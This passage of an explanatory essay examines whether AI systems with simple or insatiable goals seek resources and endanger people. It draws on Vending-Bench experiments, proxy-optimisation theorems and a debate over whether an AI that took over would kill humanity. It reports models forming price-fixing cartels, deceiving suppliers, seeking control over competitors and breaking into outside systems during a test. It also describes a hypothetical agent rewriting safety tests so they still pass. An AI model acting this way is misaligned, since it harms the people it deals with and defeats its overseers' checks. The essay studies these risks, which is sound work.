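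The model seems to have been repeating a pattern rather than maximising. The game set no upper limit on its answer, so a system that cared only about adding units could have written a million at the first step and had no reason to go up by five at a time. But a program trained to continue text can easily follow 15, 20, 25 and 30 with 35. In another trial, GPT-4o mini slowed down, which a maximiser would not have done. Its additions rose to about 10 per step and then fell back to 3, which left the level about 230 above the target.

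Pihlakas and Kuriakose give four possible explanations, including this kind of self-imitation. The models may also fall back on maximisation when they are uncertain, or their training may have added rewards together in a way that favours one objective over a balance between several. Long repetitive tasks might also shift a model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

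A third game had a hungry goal with diminishing returns. At each step, the model could add at most 10 units, split between two piles that started at 110 and 120. The reward for each pile was logarithmic, and a penalty discouraged imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gradually shifted from an even split to giving the first pile all 10 units, and continued that way until the end. The piles finished at 1,076 and 154.

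On the last step, the model earned about 0.9 points by adding 10 units to the first pile. It would have earned about 6.3 by adding them to the second, and the penalty for imbalance was 460. Over the whole trial, the model earned about 254 points from adding units. It could have earned about 337 by dividing the same 1,000 units so that both piles ended at 615. A balanced player would have taken just as many units, so the model's mistake was in how it divided them. A hint about balance in the prompt improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

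Repetition could also make a model take too little. In the fourth game, the model harvested a resource whose regrowth depended on how much was left. In one trial, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 units, then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating cycle. Under the game's formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step without ever reducing the stock. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much too soon, which slowed regrowth.

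Pihlakas and Kuriakose checked the logs by hand and published examples of the clearest failures, but did not give overall failure rates. Their results show that two older models could lose track of a limited target during a long task, even with the reward displayed. The results are much weaker evidence that either model had an unlimited goal.

### A simulated vending machine

Running a business gives a model more ways to seek resources. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. The model could research products, email suppliers, set prices and direct a second program to stock the machine. It paid a fee of $2 a day. Each run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

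The score was the model's net worth, including unsold goods at their wholesale price. Each model had five runs. One person with no previous knowledge of the task also played for five hours.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 |
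| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 |

Every model in the table lost money in its worst run. A common failure began when a supplier emailed a delivery date. The model would try to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived, and then treat the resulting error as a crisis. In one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

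Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it. The supplier had delivered the goods, and the model could have sold them if it had checked again. Instead, it sent daily demands, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second and eventually demanding more than $30,000. Someone who read only the last email might mistake this error for a willingness to do anything for money.

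Running out of memory does not explain these breakdowns well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its own did. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory.

Even apparent hoarding could be a mistake rather than a deliberate attempt to accumulate resources. In its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up more and more stock. Backlund and Petersson found that it was ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of using those it already had in storage.

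They also removed the daily fee in a set of runs with GPT-4o mini. This should have made it easier to earn money, and further sales would still have raised the score. But the model did not sell more, and it often seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Giving this model a hungry goal was not enough to make it behave like a hungry optimiser.

Language models also failed in similar ways when they ran real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Its prompt was to generate profits by selling popular products, and Anthropic reported that it came close to success but failed in curious ways. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put another Claude agent in charge of a kiosk with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*,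 the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### Maximising a bank balance

Later models have been much more successful. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, runs for a simulated year and scores models only on their final bank balance. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the new difficulties on its *Vending-Bench 2* page. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, Futurism reported in early 2026. By September, Andon Labs put GPT-6 Astra's average at $15,515.

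In this version, models were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance after one year. The goal was therefore hungry but limited in scope, since money earned after that year didn't count. It included no target balance, so the benchmark cannot show whether the models would have stopped once they reached one.

A high balance is also poor evidence of instrumental convergence, because money was the final goal. Behaviour aimed at something the score did not count, such as control over a competitor, is better evidence. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In its written reasoning, the model described a relationship "where I control the supply chain".

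Such control is an instrumental goal, like the second press in the paperclip example. The instruction to maximise money encouraged aggressive behaviour, but the idea that control would help came from the model. This is a small example of the pattern Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

Models given the same instruction behaved differently. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents and proposed coordination in a larger share of them.

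In the competition where several models ran machines at the same location, GPT-5.5 never agreed to fix prices, yet it finished ahead of Fable 5. The goal therefore didn't automatically lead to collusion, and a model could do well without it. Fable 5 had limits too, and refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

A pure maximiser would refuse only if it expected the fraud to cost it money. Andon Labs speculated that Fable 5's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an action, not on how harmful it was. If so, the refusal might have been part of its pursuit of profit. Alternatively, the refusal might have come from training against fraud, in which case the profit instruction was only one influence on the model's behaviour.

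Opus 4.8 behaved better than its immediate predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices but did not show the deception or power-seeking of Opus 4.6 and 4.7. When it turned down a dishonest plan, its reasoning usually mentioned possible penalties, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons.

Opus 4.8's lower earnings do not show that it was aiming for less money. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It earned more when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because it then had to condense its memory less often. *AutoVend* (2026), another benchmark for agents that run vending machines, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed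 or fail.

Newer models still competed aggressively in some respects. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude when they competed in September 2026, but all three deceived suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

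The models' awareness of the simulation makes this behaviour harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, and a model might treat real customers differently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives the same caution about Opus 5, which fabricated supplier bids while reaching an average of $11,182. But a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, so misconduct in a test still matters.

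### Whether the goal outlasts the instruction

The Vending-Bench results support a modest form of premise 1, because a short instruction can direct a capable model through a year of simulated decisions. They do not show that training produces simple goals, as premise 2 requires, because people wrote the goal into the prompt. The models also responded differently to that prompt, which suggests that they brought other habits or values to the task.

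One useful test would be to instruct a model to earn $1,000 and stop, while leaving it free to keep trading. If it kept earning money, experimenters could check whether it was guarding against a miscount, had forgotten the limit or was pursuing something else. They could also replace the instruction halfway through a successful run, such as by asking the model to give its money away. A model that was only following the first instruction should switch, while one that had adopted the goal might resist or secretly keep some of the money. This would be a more direct test than asking models to rank outcomes when they have no assigned goal.

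Goals can also come from the way people score a task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents which broke into outside systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand its scorer. The agents may have had a goal of getting high scores, or they may have been trying to complete the assigned task by any available means. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them.

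## When resource-seeking endangers people

In the vending machine simulations, the suppliers and customers who lost money were fictional. Premise 4 is that a powerful system with a hungry goal endangers real people if the goal leaves them out. The argument for this premise is mainly about the demand for resources. Description length also matters, because a short goal may omit most of what people care about.

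### What a short goal leaves out

GreaterWrong's entry on complexity of value shows how much a simple utility function can leave out, using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Most of these do not seem to reduce to the others. A machine designed only to maximise happiness might give people a little more freedom while it had little power, because freedom often makes people happier. With enough power, it would find more effective ways to increase happiness, such as keeping a huge number of brains permanently in their happiest state.

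The entry's claim applies to an AI whose makers must specify its whole goal in advance, with no later information from people. It says that human values contain many independent facts, that no short rule generates them, and that leaving some out can destroy most of the value. Suppose an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, because the missing 50 might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious and enjoy the result.

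Almost no string of 1,000 bytes has a description even ten bytes shorter, which supports the second idea. But human values are not a random string, so this is a reason to distrust the next short formula for them but doesn't prove that no such formula exists. The third idea depends on which bytes are missing, since an AI that lacked only the 50 bytes about people's taste in music would do far less damage.

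*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers what would happen if a machine took a short moral theory literally. Its example is a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that enforces any principles it is given across the whole universe. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie would fill the universe with tiny, identical minds, a form of the hedonium described earlier. If told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because their present desires conflict.

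None of these goals ignores people the way a paperclip maximiser does. Premise 4 is too narrow in one respect, because a goal that covers only part of what people value can also endanger them. But the genie can do almost anything, so these stories don't show how much power a machine needs before an omission from its goal becomes dangerous.

### A model with omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the genie story into a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. A robot receives a proxy, a utility function that covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. Every attribute uses up a shared resource, and once that resource runs out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

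Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

The model's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. True utility, the sum of all four, rose at first, levelled off and then fell, as it did with every other pair of attributes. If the lowest possible amount of each attribute is zero, the best total is 20, with 5 of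 each. Maximising the sum of any two attributes gives about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and they share a budget:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of either attribute doubles the resources that attribute requires. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone because beauty (y) is hard to measure. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, which requires 8 + 8 = 16 units of resources. The robot might then take the following path.

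| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Robot has used the spare budget | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Robot trades beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Robot continues trading | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy is at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The robot does some good while it has spare budget. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty by a larger amount, and the final gain of 0.08 in happiness reduces beauty by one unit. The best possible world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, and a true utility of 6.64.

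If happiness and beauty had both started at 2, true utility would have been 4, and the same robot would have raised it slightly to 4.25. The floor on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would push it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would drop to about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any fixed proxy of this kind can eventually push true utility below any chosen level, as long as the floors are low enough. The condition is roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either undesirable or impossible to achieve with the available resources. It holds, for example, when further increases in each attribute add less and less utility for the resources they use, and some technical requirements are met.

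Neth argues that this condition does not identify when proxies do harm. It holds in the world that starts with 2 of each, even though the robot improves that world. It also excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, though a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy never produces the best result. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today, so maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds whether the world starts with 2 or 3 of each, but Actual Balance holds only if it starts with 3.

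Suppose the proxy is the number of paperclips and human survival is one of the omitted attributes. Almost everyone would accept Actual Balance here, since no number of paperclips would make up for human extinction. If the model's other assumptions hold, premise 4 follows.

One of those assumptions is that the proxy always rises with the attributes it covers, which makes the goal hungry. If Neth's robot maximised min(x, 3) instead of x, the world with 3 of each would already get the highest possible score, so the robot would have no reason to reduce beauty. Another assumption is that omitted attributes only use up resources. In practice, people may be useful to the system, which would then spare them for as long as it needed them, as the pi-calculating machine described earlier would.

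A proxy can also be harmless if people place a high enough value on what it covers. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x but is worth twice as much, so giving up all of x is the right choice. Even when maximising the proxy would eventually do harm, stopping early may leave people better off. Neth points out that the theorems describe the long run and do not establish how soon the damage begins.

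Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that a robot can do good if it keeps the attributes its proxy omits constant, or if people update the proxy often enough as the world changes. Either method could protect people from a system with a hungry goal. But designers often omit an attribute because they cannot measure it, as Neth notes, and an attribute they cannot measure is also hard to hold constant. People can update the proxy only if the robot lets them.

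### A short goal and an uninformed one

The model counts how many attributes a goal omits, not how many bits it contains. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about people's preferences a goal needs before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They considered goals that score outcomes and that designers fix in advance. If r* is what people prefer and r̂ is the goal the agent receives, their bound is

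I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p.

The left-hand side is the number of bits that r̂ carries about r*. On the right, p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when maximising an arbitrary goal would give worse results. The designers need to supply enough information to identify a safe outcome and alternatives to it, because many outcomes may be out of the agent's reach.

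The size of this bound depends on figures that nobody knows. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and maximising an arbitrary goal gives about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 4 million bits of information about people. That is half a megabyte, far less than the text AI companies already train systems on. Marklund and colleagues get an impractical amount by assuming that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might have to do this for millions or billions of outcomes.

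The proof also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be huge. But people's preferences have patterns that connect very different outcomes. Someone who objects to being poisoned will probably object to being crushed too, so a designer may not need to explain every disaster separately.

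The result still shows how simplicity can matter, because a short goal of this fixed kind cannot contain much information about people. A goal of 300 bits can contain at most 300 bits of it, so it fails the test whenever the bound is higher. A goal of a billion bits can contain far more, but it may contain none, as with the goal of making copies of a long random string.

A goal such as "find out what people want and do it" is an exception because, although it is short, it directs the agent to information that the goal does not contain. The proof does not cover goals that change as the agent learns, and Marklund and colleagues suggest such continued learning as a possible way to avoid catastrophe.

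Their paper also supports the word "powerful" in premise 4. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and scores higher for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading becomes dangerous. A very capable agent could raise the safety limits and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still passed, which would make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent that changed the code at random would probably not get any change accepted. They also proved, under a mild condition, that weakly optimising a goal with very little information about people can still do some good.

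### One goal or sixteen

People's safety depends on whether a system's goal covers them, not on how many other things it covers. A system that pursues sixteen things, including paperclips, giant clocks, blue glass and prime numbers carved in rock, has a longer goal than a paperclip maximiser but no more reason to keep people alive. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising a proxy that covers fifteen of sixteen attributes still drives the omitted one to its minimum.

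In 2010, Wei Dai distinguished the complexity of a system's values from the complexity of the world it creates. A system might have every ordinary human value, plus a much stronger desire for marble spheres. While it had little power, it might behave like a person with an odd hobby. If it gained control of a galaxy, it could turn nearly all the matter into spheres, even though its values would be more complex than any human's. A weaker desire could have the same effect if it were insatiable and the system's other desires were not.

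The opposite mistake is to assume that a simple goal must produce a world that looks simple. Filling the universe with spheres would require mines, power stations and ships able to cross the space between galaxies. In the strict sense of description length, the best outcome for a simple goal can still be simple. If S is the set of possible outcomes and is finite, a program can check each one and print the best, so

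K(best outcome) ≤ K(S) + K(U) + c.

But an elaborate civilisation of machines would be no comfort to people if none of them survived to live in it.

A complex goal may also include some concern for people, and how much this helps them depends on the shape of the utility function. Suppose a system divides its resources among sixteen aims, one of which is human welfare, and its utility is

U = w_1·ln(r_1) + w_2·ln(r_2) + … + w_16·ln(r_16),

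where r_i is the amount it spends on aim i and the weights w_i add up to 1. The best plan gives each aim a share equal to its weight. If human welfare has a weight of one in a million, it receives a millionth of the resources, which would be an enormous amount for a system that controlled a galaxy. If the logarithms were removed, the system would spend everything on the aim with the largest weight, and people would get nothing. Both goals are hungry and almost equally long.

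### What it would cost to spare people

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a satiable system would probably destroy humanity. It may need the resources of a whole solar system or galaxy before it is satisfied, and may see people as rivals for those resources. People could also threaten the system by building another superintelligence. Even if people were neither rivals nor a threat, the system would begin its work on Earth and could make the planet uninhabitable by gathering what it needed. If this is right, premise 4 is also too narrow, because it requires a hungry goal.

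Their comparison with chimpanzees, mentioned earlier, is also an answer to the suggestion that an AI could gather its resources elsewhere. People can take the chimpanzees' land without giving up any they already have. Similarly, an AI could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system.

Soares made a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* about an AI with no concern at all for people or other sentient life. Such an AI would use the energy in living things whenever it could get more energy from them than it used to collect it, even if the Sun offered vastly more. It might also enclose the Sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth.

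Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it could increase its resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of this gain would come from working faster. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the resources an AI could reach shrink steadily to nothing over 10 billion years, as distant galaxies move out of range. A delay of one month then costs it

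(1/12) / 10^10 ≈ 8 × 10^−12

of those resources, or about one part in 120 billion. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it will spare people as long as it values their survival at more than that fraction of everything it could otherwise achieve. Christiano observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People already spend far more than this on causes such as protecting the environment, so a very slight concern could be enough.

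This makes the comparison with chimpanzees less convincing. Protecting chimpanzees' land may require a farmer at the edge of a forest to give up a large share of the land within reach, whereas the Earth would be a tiny share of what a superintelligence could use. But people may be in more danger than chimpanzees in one respect. Chimpanzees cannot build a rival to humanity, while people might be able to build a rival to the superintelligence.

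An AI can lose much more by sparing people if they pose a threat to it. If leaving them alive creates a one-in-a-million chance that they build a superintelligence that takes everything, the AI's expected loss is a millionth of what it could otherwise achieve, which is a thousand times Christiano's highest figure. The same risk could lead a satiable AI to attack even though it has no use for the Earth's resources. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

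The size of the threat would depend on the AI's power. Christiano's argument is strongest for an AI that has already secured its position. A weaker AI might have to kill many people to win a conflict, or threaten to do so to make them give in, and he considers this a serious danger. Soares's argument about threats requires an AI that could kill everyone but would struggle to guard the survivors. That could be true briefly during a takeover, but it becomes less plausible as the AI grows stronger.

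Speed matters most if several AIs are competing. If two were at war, protecting people might slow one of them by a few days and reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 45%. That AI would lose, in expectation, a twentieth of everything at stake, and slight concern for people would not outweigh the loss. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so any fight over resources would be short. If he is right, the winner would give up less by sparing people, and his case depends more heavily on the AI having no concern for them.

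An AI with no concern for people at all would not give up even the tiny share of its resources that Christiano thought it would take to spare them. Soares said he wrote the essay to explain this basic point, not to show that an AI would be so indifferent. In his reply to Christiano, he accepted that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. But he expected the AI to create an improved copy of humanity to suit its own tastes, and he counted this as killing people. Similarly, someone who wanted to protect nature might also want to redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

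Christiano therefore needs to assume that an AI's slight concern would be for the people who actually exist, and that no equally slight preference would count against them. He expects preferences to form messily and doubts that most minds have simple, coherent ones. Simplicity matters more here than it did for the system with sixteen aims, because a single simple goal that leaves people out gives them no weight at all, while a messy set of values could easily give them a weight of one in a billion. But if GreaterWrong's entry is right that small errors in a definition can destroy most of its value, the AI might use that billionth for something people would not want.

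Christiano thought that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a probability closer to 50% than 99%. Another commenter in the same discussion first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, and later lowered this to about 20%. These are personal judgements, and nobody has a model that could check them.
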